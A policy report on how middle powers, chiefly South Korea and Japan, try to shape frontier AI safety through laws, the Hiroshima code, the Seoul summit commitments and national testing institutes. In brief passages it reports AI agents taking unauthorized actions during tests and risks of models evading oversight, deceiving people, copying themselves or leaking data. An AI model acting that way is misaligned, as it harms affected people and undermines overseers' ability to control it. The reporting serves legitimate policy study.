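# Middle powers and frontier AI safety: South Korea, Japan and similar states

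## What a middle power in AI is, and what it can use

In AI policy, a middle power is a state that hosts no developer of the most advanced AI models but still matters as a market, rule-maker, supplier or tester. South Korea and Japan are the clearest examples. Both build capable AI and make parts that American data centres need, but the most advanced models come from companies in the United States and China. Since 2023, Korea, Japan and several similar states have written AI laws, opened public testing institutes and hosted summits, hoping to make those models safer. They have also spent heavily on AI at home for fear of falling further behind. Researchers and officials disagree about whether such states can change what the leading developers do.

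### Frontier models and training compute

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, from writing software to summarising a contract, whereas older systems did one job, such as reading number plates. A developer trains the model on very large amounts of text, images and other data, and other firms then build products on it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The frontier moves, so an unchanged model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next.

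Lawmakers who want a fixed threshold have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. Engineers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second, which is a measure of speed.

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes how the research organisation Epoch AI does this. One method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the training time. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual yardstick, can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, one chip does roughly 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a developer would need some 29,000 of them to reach 10^26 in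 that time. Another method uses the size of the model and its training data. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of a word) in the training data, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens also needs about 10^26. When Epoch AI can use neither method, it estimates compute from test scores by comparing the model with others whose compute it knows.

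California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. European regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", though the developer may try to rebut the presumption. Korea also uses 10^26, but as one of three conditions that a model must meet together (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's extra duties but fall outside Korea's class.

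Compute is at best a proxy for capability, because it measures what goes into a model, and developers keep learning to build more capable models with less. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but comparable results on several benchmarks. A legal threshold set in FLOPs will tend to miss such models.

### The risks at issue

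Frontier safety policy deals with three severe harms and leaves problems such as biased hiring software and bad medical advice mostly to other rules. The first is weapons uplift, where a model significantly helps a government or private group develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is cyberattack, where a model finds and exploits flaws in other people's computer systems. The third is loss of control, which, for Schwab and colleagues, covers systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down, that get around human oversight, or that repeatedly improve themselves.

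Some of this has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. This is good evidence that agents overstep their limits, but much weaker evidence that a model could keep running when people are determined to switch it off.

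These harms come from dangerous abilities that a model acquires in training and that every product built on it inherits. An official who inspects a single product, such as a customer-service assistant, may see no sign of these abilities. The best time to act is before the developer releases the model, but for a middle power such as Korea or Japan, the model at that point is in another country and subject to another government's law.

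### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have used the term "middle power" for decades without agreeing on what it means. Some rank states by economic and military strength. Others look at regional influence, how a state behaves in multilateral bodies, or whether its diplomats call it a middle power.

Writers on AI have narrowed the term. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht applies it to "most advanced economies that are not the US or China", including Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), a later paper that urges these states to compete at adopting frontier AI, puts more weight on capacity than on wealth. The version published by the Foundation for American Innovation describes middle powers as states with "significant institutional and industrial capacity but without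 frontier AI development capability".

Schwab and colleagues drop wealth from the definition of a middle power. They define one as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must show. They made the change because a definition based on national income would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the paper's sample of twenty jurisdictions.

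From here on, "middle power" has this last sense, with supply added to the sources of weight because so much of what Korea and Japan contribute to AI comes from their factories. This sense fits the question better than the alternatives because Korea's power over a frontier developer is limited by where the developer is based and has little to do with Korea's income per head. Schwab and colleagues describe the shared problem as having to govern models from companies that a state "cannot license or tax". This slightly overstates the problem, since a government can tax a foreign firm's local sales and fine it for breaking local law, though it cannot decide whether the firm trains its next model.

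A few countries are borderline cases. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, and both companies train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues still count both countries as middle powers because neither company had trained a model with 10^26 operations, according to outside estimates up to 30 July 2026. The United Kingdom is borderline because Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading laboratories, has its head office in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. Stanford HAI credits DeepMind's models to Google when it ranks organisations. Schwab and colleagues include the UK in their sample, but a strict reader could object because their own test asks where a developer has its headquarters.

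According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), one Japanese project plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. By the arithmetic above, that should be enough to pass the 10^26 threshold in a few months of training. Japan could then host a "frontier developer" on paper and still be far behind the leading companies, so the definition of a frontier model has to rest on capability, with compute as a rough check.

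### The size of the gap

The best recent estimate of where the world's AI compute is located, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records. Its October 2026 figures put 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes for itself. All other countries together have less than a fifth. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) puts the combined US and Chinese share at over 90 per cent. That is closer to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, a May 2025 tally of large chip clusters, in which the United States had about three-quarters and China 15 per cent. The customs-based estimate is newer and probably more reliable, since it should also include chips outside the large clusters. By either Epoch AI estimate, Japan, Germany and France, which used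 to be leaders in scientific supercomputing, now have only small shares of AI compute.

Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They also run data centres abroad, so a chip in Tokyo may belong to a company in Seattle. Catching up is even harder because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. A country must therefore buy about two and a half times as much each year as the year before to keep its share of new capacity.

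Funding and models show a similar drop after the top two countries, though Korea does better on models than expected from its funding. The figures below are from Stanford HAI.

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 (US$ billion) | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 50 |
| China | 12.4 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 1 |
| France | 4.4 | 1 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 5 |
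| Japan | 1.1 | none listed |

Korea and Japan together drew about one per cent as much private AI investment as the United States. That comparison leaves out public money, which makes up most of the investment in some countries. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Korea's government has budgeted a record 9.4 trillion won for AI in 2027 (Kim 2026, *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*), more than three times the country's private investment in 2025. That is still only about one per cent of the $700 billion or more that the same five American companies will spend on capital projects in 2026, according to Brookings.

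The count of notable models needs care because Epoch AI's staff pick them by hand, for technical advances, historical significance or heavy citation, and keep adding older models. Stanford HAI took its snapshot in February 2026. By a later count from Korea's science ministry, reported by Brookings, the 2025 totals had risen to 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for Korea. Four more Korean models joined the list in the first half of 2026. Third place is a real achievement given Korea's resources, but "notable" is a lower bar than "frontier", and Brookings judges that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones.

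The gap between the two leaders, the United States and China, is much smaller. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. In November, Lim Jong-in, an expert at a Korea Times roundtable, put China at about 90 per cent of the American level. *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity* (Nam, 2026) reports his guess that the United States has 50 per cent of the world's capacity to develop frontier models, China 40 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. His rough estimates give China a much larger share than its share of chips would, but they are consistent with the other measures in showing that everyone else has only a small share.

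### Five means of influence, and the dilemma

A middle power can put pressure on a foreign AI developer in five ways. It can pass a law that binds anyone who offers a model in its market, and fine those who break it. It can set up a public institute to test models, so that its ministers don't have to rely on the developer's word about what a model can do. It can use its place in the supply chain. Europe, Japan and Korea sell the American industry lithography machines, wafers, chip materials and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that AI processors need. A middle power can also host talks. An opinion article in The Korea Times argued in early 2026 that Korea and its peers can bring deadlocked rivals to the table without seeming to seek dominance. Finally, it can act jointly with other states by pooling markets, money or testing staff.

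A middle power can compel a company only through law or supply. Testing before release usually depends on a developer's willingness to hand over the model, and a summit depends on its guests' cooperation. Threatening to withhold supply is also delicate. Draudt-Véjares and Lee describe Korea's strategy as making itself hard to replace inside the American system and bargaining from that position. They warn that Korea remains the smaller partner and could become trapped.

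Each of these tools has drawbacks, and those of law worry Seoul and Tokyo most. A strict rule first burdens domestic developers, who are already behind, while the foreign leader may be able to satisfy it with paperwork alone. Schwab and colleagues explain why by contrasting AI with data protection. When the EU's data protection law took effect, companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had little reason to keep weaker ones running elsewhere. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents. Training the model is the expensive part and is already done by then, so writing more documentation for one country than another costs little.

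One serious counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and a developer that had to build a separate version for each market would soon find it cheaper to build one safe version for all of them. If that is right, one jurisdiction's rules can set a minimum safety standard worldwide, at least among the companies that sign the code. The argument therefore depends on whether a rule requires a change to the model or only to the paperwork, and on the size of the market. The EU is large enough that developers will accept demanding rules to sell there. In a smaller country, Leicht points out, the costs of compliance could outweigh the profits and lead a company to stop offering its full range of products.

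Staying out does not protect a middle power either. An attacker can use an American model against a Korean bank even if the model is not sold in Korea. Leicht told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that most countries outside the United States and China are on course to take all of the risk from AI and almost none of the benefit. To defend themselves they will need the strongest models, which they can get only from the companies they might wish to regulate, and only for as long as the American or Chinese government allows it. A middle power that regulates strictly may fall behind, and perhaps lose access to the leading models, without making those models any safer. If it does nothing, it still faces the same models and risks, and others set the terms.

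## 2023 to 2024: the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul summit

Japan and Korea each hosted international talks on AI safety before either had an AI law. Japan held the 2023 presidency of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and Korea co-hosted a global AI summit with the UK in May 2024. Both governments used their role as host to collect safety promises from developers whose work they had no power to stop.

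### Japan's code of conduct

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. In September the G7's digital ministers committed to drafting guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, and on 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed both texts. The ministers endorsed a larger package, the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, on 1 December. It extends the principles for developers to everyone else who builds or uses AI, as far as their role and capacity allow. The Government of Japan (2024) describes the package as the world's first international framework of its kind. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024), in *Enhancements and Next Steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, make the narrower claim that it was the first such package the G7 leaders had agreed on.

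The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions for frontier developers. Under the code, developers should test their systems at several points, especially before release, using independent outside testers as well as their own staff. After release, they should keep looking for flaws and misuse. For every significant new release, they should publish a report on what the system can and cannot do, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They should also share information about incidents with governments and other developers, disclose their risk management policies, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves and disloyal staff. The other actions concern labels for AI-generated content, safety research, work on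 problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

The code lists risks such as AI helping people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also lists models that copy themselves or train other models, a risk close to loss of control, along with bias, disinformation and threats to privacy.

The Hiroshima code of conduct is voluntary, and each government may apply it in its own way. Under the code, developers should not build or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, but they are not expected to say beforehand how much risk is substantial or how to tell when a system poses that much, so it is very hard to show that a company has broken the code.

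Inflection AI, an American developer that supported the code, credited Japan with using its presidency to start a wide review of what companies should promise. It also wrote that the code built on commitments made at the White House in July 2023 and would extend them beyond the United States. On that account, Japan took a largely American list and won the agreement of six other governments within months, contributing more to the reach of the rules than to their content.

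### Who reports under the code

The G7 also promised in the code to develop monitoring tools. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the members gave this job to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The resulting public questionnaire, built around the eleven actions, opened on 7 February 2025.

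Participants must answer every question and report at least once a year. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires OECD staff to check that an organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. The staff do not check whether the answers are true. An organisation can lose its listing for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report, but somebody outside the OECD would probably have to discover the problem.

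Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counts 19 companies in the first batch of responses, from April 2025. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, including ones by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. OECD analysts found that many participants were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Participants also told the Japanese ministry that reporting had internal benefits. Both findings are based on self-reporting by organisations that chose to take part.

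A second version followed on 28 May 2026. It is simpler for small firms and has separate questions for organisations that train models, those that build applications and those that only use AI. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. By the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list had about 60 reports, counting repeat filings. Japanese organisations had filed 17, more than any other country's, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each reported twice. Mistral AI had pledged to report but had not yet done so. The Japanese companies SoftBank and Preferred Networks had filed in April 2025 and pledged to use the new version, but had not filed again, despite the rule to report annually.

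The list contains no report by Meta, xAI, Samsung or Naver. Korea's only entries come from a preparatory school and a small company called By My Side Labs. Many of the newer participants elsewhere are users of AI, such as the Paris transport operator RATP, so the growing total is weak evidence about frontier models. Japan did persuade several leading American developers to answer the same questions in public, which makes the developers easier to compare. The reports cannot show whether this changed how any of those developers trains or releases a model.

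### Three government texts from Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the UK held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. President Yoon Suk Yeol of Korea and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired an online session for leaders on the first day, and ministers met on the second. The governments produced three texts, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full.

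The European Union and ten countries signed the Seoul Declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports that China signed the declaration at Bletchley, did not sign in Seoul, and signed again at the next summit in Paris. The leaders in Seoul listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as related goals. They supported putting the Hiroshima code into practice, acknowledged the "particular responsibility" of frontier developers, and backed the creation of AI safety institutes, but the declaration set no rules for developers.

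Its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, has the same signatories and more practical aims. The governments said they might share information about models, exchange or jointly build evaluations and data sets, and monitor safety incidents. They also said they aimed to form an international network, which the safety institutes later did. Nearly every item is qualified by "may" or "as appropriate", so signing did not oblige a government to share anything specific.

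Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the wider Seoul Ministerial Statement, but China again did not. The additional signatories included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The statement is also the most specific of the three texts about danger. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups to acquire chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which such risks become severe, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France.

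In the ministerial text, the ministers accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". That limit matters a great deal for middle powers, because most frontier models were developed in the United States. Korea's and Japan's own models were probably not at the frontier, and the text gave the two countries no role in checking the American models their citizens were using.

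### What the companies promised

The UK and Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the summit. Sixteen companies signed. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE, Naver and Samsung Electronics from Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, just before the French summit. This brought the total to twenty companies, three of them Chinese. No Japanese company is on the list, nor are China's DeepSeek and Alibaba.

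A company's first step under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is to assess the severe risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It has to consider both what the model can do and how well the safeguards work.

The company must also set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. For example, it might decide that a model crosses the threshold if it can guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. The company should explain how it chose the threshold, give examples of situations that would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models are to the threshold. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which in principle rules out thresholds too vague for any model to breach.

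The company then describes how it will keep risk below the threshold, perhaps by training the model to refuse certain requests or by guarding the weights more closely. If a model reaches the threshold anyway, the company may continue only if it judges that the risk remaining after mitigation is below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

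The signatories also agreed to assign staff and resources to this work and to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. They may withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or if it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share more with "trusted actors", including their home governments, which the text defines as those of the countries where the companies are headquartered. Korea could therefore expect fuller information from Samsung and Naver, but had no such claim on OpenAI or Google.

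The company chooses the threshold and judges whether its own model has crossed it. It may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. These are large gaps, but the promise to halt is much firmer than anything in the Hiroshima code, because the company writes down in advance the condition under which it will halt.

### What the companies did

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so they had little left to do. Naver had one by June 2024, and several others waited until close to the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, reported nine days after the deadline that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. It gave six companies an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus.

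More frameworks appeared over the following months. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one, over half of them in 2025. That month, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not met their commitments.

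The most detailed review is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It assessed twelve frameworks and named six signatories that had published none. IBM and Samsung appear in neither group. The results are grouped below by the companies' home countries.

| Home of the signatory | Framework assessed by Stelling and colleagues | No framework assessed |
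|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Middle powers | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |

The American companies were thus more likely to keep the promise to publish than companies from the middle powers, whose governments had done much to promote it. A company at the frontier has more staff for such work and more reason to think about dangerous capabilities that its next model may have.

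Stelling and colleagues scored each published framework on 65 criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, while OpenAI scored 33 and G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, scored 24. Naver and Cohere scored lowest, with 10 and 8 per cent respectively.

The scoring is deliberately harsh because the reviewers compared a very young practice with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. But the frameworks also fall short of what the companies have already shown to be possible. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

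The frameworks are weakest on points central to what the companies promised in Seoul. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Most used language like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. The reviewers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

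Stelling and colleagues reviewed companies' documents, not their conduct, so a company would score badly for a thin document even if its internal practices were careful, and could score well for promises it ignores. Their review therefore supports only the conclusion that the Commitments led to a set of public documents, most of which are too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its promises.

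### Naver and Samsung

Korea's two signatories responded very differently. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* described Naver's 2024 framework as the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. The framework covers two risks, misuse and loss of control, and describes loss of control as the "severe disempowerment of the human species". Naver planned to assess its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. Because larger systems usually perform better, Naver (2024) allowed the amount of computing to be used as an indicator of performance. For misuse, it used a matrix that compares a system's purpose with how much protection it needs.

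Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 90 per cent for assigning final decisions to its board or a risk management committee, which tied it with OpenAI for the highest score on that criterion. Naver scored zero on internal audit, however, and only 7 per cent on identifying risks.

Naver replaced this framework with version 2.0 in 2026. Edaily reported in July that the old version centred on individual models, while the new one manages AI services, which may run on several models, and takes account of context as well as performance. Naver made the change to fit its strategy of putting AI into search, shopping and other services, and in response to Korea's AI Basic Act. The change makes sense for a company that earns money from services, but it seems to move away from the frontier-model thresholds that the Commitments were about.

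Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is a five-page document about on-device AI, which runs on devices such as phones and household appliances. Samsung promises to test models for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and to attack them in an isolated environment to find weaknesses. If testers find a problem, developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one. The framework contains no threshold for severe risks and no promise to halt.

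On its *AI Ethics* page, last updated in June 2026, Samsung nevertheless reports that it fulfilled its commitments under the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" by announcing this framework in February 2025. Samsung also signed a separate text, the Commitments, which contains the thresholds and asks for a framework "focused on severe risks". Samsung's document falls short of that standard. However, the Commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to do, so it is unclear what Samsung's signature was supposed to change.

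### From promise to law

Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said when the Commitments came out that they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Two jurisdictions have since written safety frameworks into their rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models that they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

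Both regimes adopted Seoul's central idea that a developer should write down how it will manage severe risks and show the result to others. California also penalizes developers that violate their own frameworks, but because each company chooses its own commitments, a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. SB 53 also attaches duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and Schwab and colleagues point out that neither category has a direct counterpart in EU law.

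The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for this. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) records that writers on AI policy had suggested as early as 2023 that governments might turn company frameworks into regulation. The summit made that step easier, because by the time legislators acted, most of the large American developers had already promised to write such a framework.

### Korea's share

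Schwab and colleagues write that middle powers have shaped both the summits and the Hiroshima Process. Assessing that claim for Korea requires separating what the companies signed from how they came to sign it.

Most of the content of the Commitments was older than the summit. The thresholds and conditions for stopping came from the companies' existing frameworks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. The signatories also affirmed eight current best practices, such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content, and all eight have counterparts among the eleven actions of the Hiroshima code. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, named the Hiroshima code, the American voluntary commitments and the Bletchley agreements as foundations. On this evidence, Japan's influence on the Seoul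 text is clearer than Korea's.

The UK brought the summit series and some experience of bargaining with the same companies, with mixed results. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, which cites Politico.

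Korea co-chaired the sessions, and its two best-known technology companies signed. Korea may also have widened the agenda. The stress on innovation suits its effort to catch up, and the ministerial statement encourages low-power AI chips, which could benefit Korea's chipmakers. But none of the Seoul texts attributes a clause to Korea, so this is a guess based on its likely motives.

The better argument for Korean influence is that more companies published frameworks after Seoul. Three of the signatories had one before the summit, and nine more published one afterwards, many of them in the year of the deadline. Some would perhaps have done so anyway, but the signatories had publicly promised two governments that they would publish by a set date. Watchdogs could check whether they had kept that promise, and a company such as Meta or Amazon had to publish or be visibly late. Korea can fairly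 claim part of the credit, together with the UK.

The effect was weaker in China, where a Korean co-host might have hoped to make the most difference. Zhipu AI signed in Seoul but had published no framework by the time of the reviews. Seventeen Chinese developers made separate safety commitments at home, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* describes as similar, including a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines". The Seoul summit may have influenced these commitments, or they may have been an independent response to the same concerns.

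Lee Jong-ho, Korea's science minister, said in the joint announcement that he expected companies to take effective safety measures throughout a system's life. He also hoped they would build links with "the 'AI Safety Institute' in the future", although Korea had not yet opened one.

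## 2024 to 2026: the safety institutes of Japan and Korea

Japan opened its AI safety institute, J-AISI, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. Korea opened its own, K-AISI, in November 2024. The UK had set up the first such institute in November 2023, and the two Asian ones attempt some of the same work with far fewer people. Either can test a model that is already on sale or free to download, but they need the developer's consent to test a frontier model before release.

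### Mandate, staff and money

J-AISI is more like a joint government office than a laboratory. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public research and technology bodies take part in its work, according to slides the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) issued in July. The Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews policy, and the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, chairs a committee that oversees projects. Murakami is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo. The institute was set up before the AI Promotion Act and operates under government directives.

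K-AISI belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body under the science ministry, MSIT. It opened shortly before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which gave it a legal basis in Article 12. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Seungmin Helen Lee, 2026) describes its job under the Act as analysing safety risks and working with others on them. The director, Kim Myung-joo, promised at the start that it would not be a regulator (The Asia Business Daily, *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*).

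Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model, and similar bodies in other middle powers mostly lack enforcement powers too. The UK's AI Security Institute has no such power either, but it is much larger.

| | J-AISI | K-AISI | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 2024 | November 2024 | November 2023 |
| Host | IPA | ETRI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
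| Staff | About 30, some shared with other bodies | 8 at the start, about 30 planned | More than 200, with a target of 300 |
| Money | ¥380 million in the 2024 supplementary budget | Sharp rise planned for 2026 | £100 million at the start |
| Tests before release | Planned | None by August 2026 | Yes, by agreement with developers |

The Japanese and British staffing and funding figures come from a comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office, which calls the Japanese institute's resources overwhelmingly smaller. The UK's starting fund was about fifty times Japan's supplementary budget. The two sums may cover different periods, so the gap in yearly spending could be smaller.

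The Japanese government plans to double J-AISI's staff. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported the draft plan in mid-December 2025, and the cabinet approved the final version on 23 December. The institute still had about 30 people in March 2026. Even after doubling, it would have less than a third of the UK institute's current staff.

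### How J-AISI tests a system

Much of what the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) produces is guidance for companies that build or buy AI products. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists handbooks on data quality, incident response and the job of a chief AI officer.

Japan's institute bases its testing on two guides. The first lists ten things to check: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. The second explains how to red-team a system. In September 2025 the institute added the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, a free, open-source tool that companies can use to turn the guides into tests.

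Suppose a bank wants to check its customer-service chatbot for toxic output. The first guide describes the goal as a system that can control harmful information, such as advice on terrorism or crime. To test for this, the bank needs concrete questions. It can use the test data supplied with the tool or write its own, perhaps based on real customer requests. A second AI model, the evaluator, assesses the chatbot's answers. The bank's staff then decide whether the chatbot is safe enough to launch.

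Companies have the most trouble with that decision. A task force of Japanese and foreign companies, including NTT, Fujitsu and Microsoft, began examining the tool in October 2025. It found that nobody had set clear thresholds, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026). The bank might learn that its chatbot gave harmful answers to 3% of questions but not know whether that rate is acceptable.

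The companies also suggested using several evaluator models, because one model's bias or randomness can distort the scores. They wanted better tests for AI agents and for attacks that wear down a system's defences over several messages.

For frontier safety, the tool has a more basic limitation, because none of the ten checks deals with a model that evades human control.

J-AISI has started preparing to work on frontier models. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. Its March 2026 report included a plan to build an environment for third-party evaluation and then use it to study how people might misuse frontier AI. The government's 2026 order to test models for cyber risk made this work more urgent. By August, though, Korea's science ministry knew of no evaluation that Japan had published of a commercial model, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety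 before launch?* (2026).

### What K-AISI has tested

The Korea AI Safety Institute (K-AISI) begins with more severe risks. Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need attention at the national level: help with chemical or biological weapons, and evasion of human oversight. The ministers in Seoul had also singled these out. Staff choose indicators for each risk, build data sets and tools, and then run the tests. Jung Hyun-jung's *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (October 2026) describes staff testing recent Korean and foreign models for cyber risks, national-security risks and autonomous behaviour by agents.

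The institute tested 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026, or about one every twelve days. With so few staff, it probably used standard sets of questions for most of them and had little time for long investigations. Outsiders cannot check this because K-AISI published little more than the models' names and the items tested, as Lee Na-yeon reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (2026). People in the industry suspected that the institute did not want to show how far Korean models, including those in a government-led development project, were behind American ones.

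In December 2025, South Korea's science ministry announced that Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean company Kakao, had scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models dated from 2024, so the comparison reveals little about frontier models.

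K-AISI published a much fuller account in June 2026, after a joint test with Singapore's institute. The two institutes tested whether an AI agent (a model that uses tools such as email or a database to complete a task) might leak sensitive data while doing an ordinary job, with no attacker involved. For example, an agent asked to send a colleague a short summary might attach the whole customer file.

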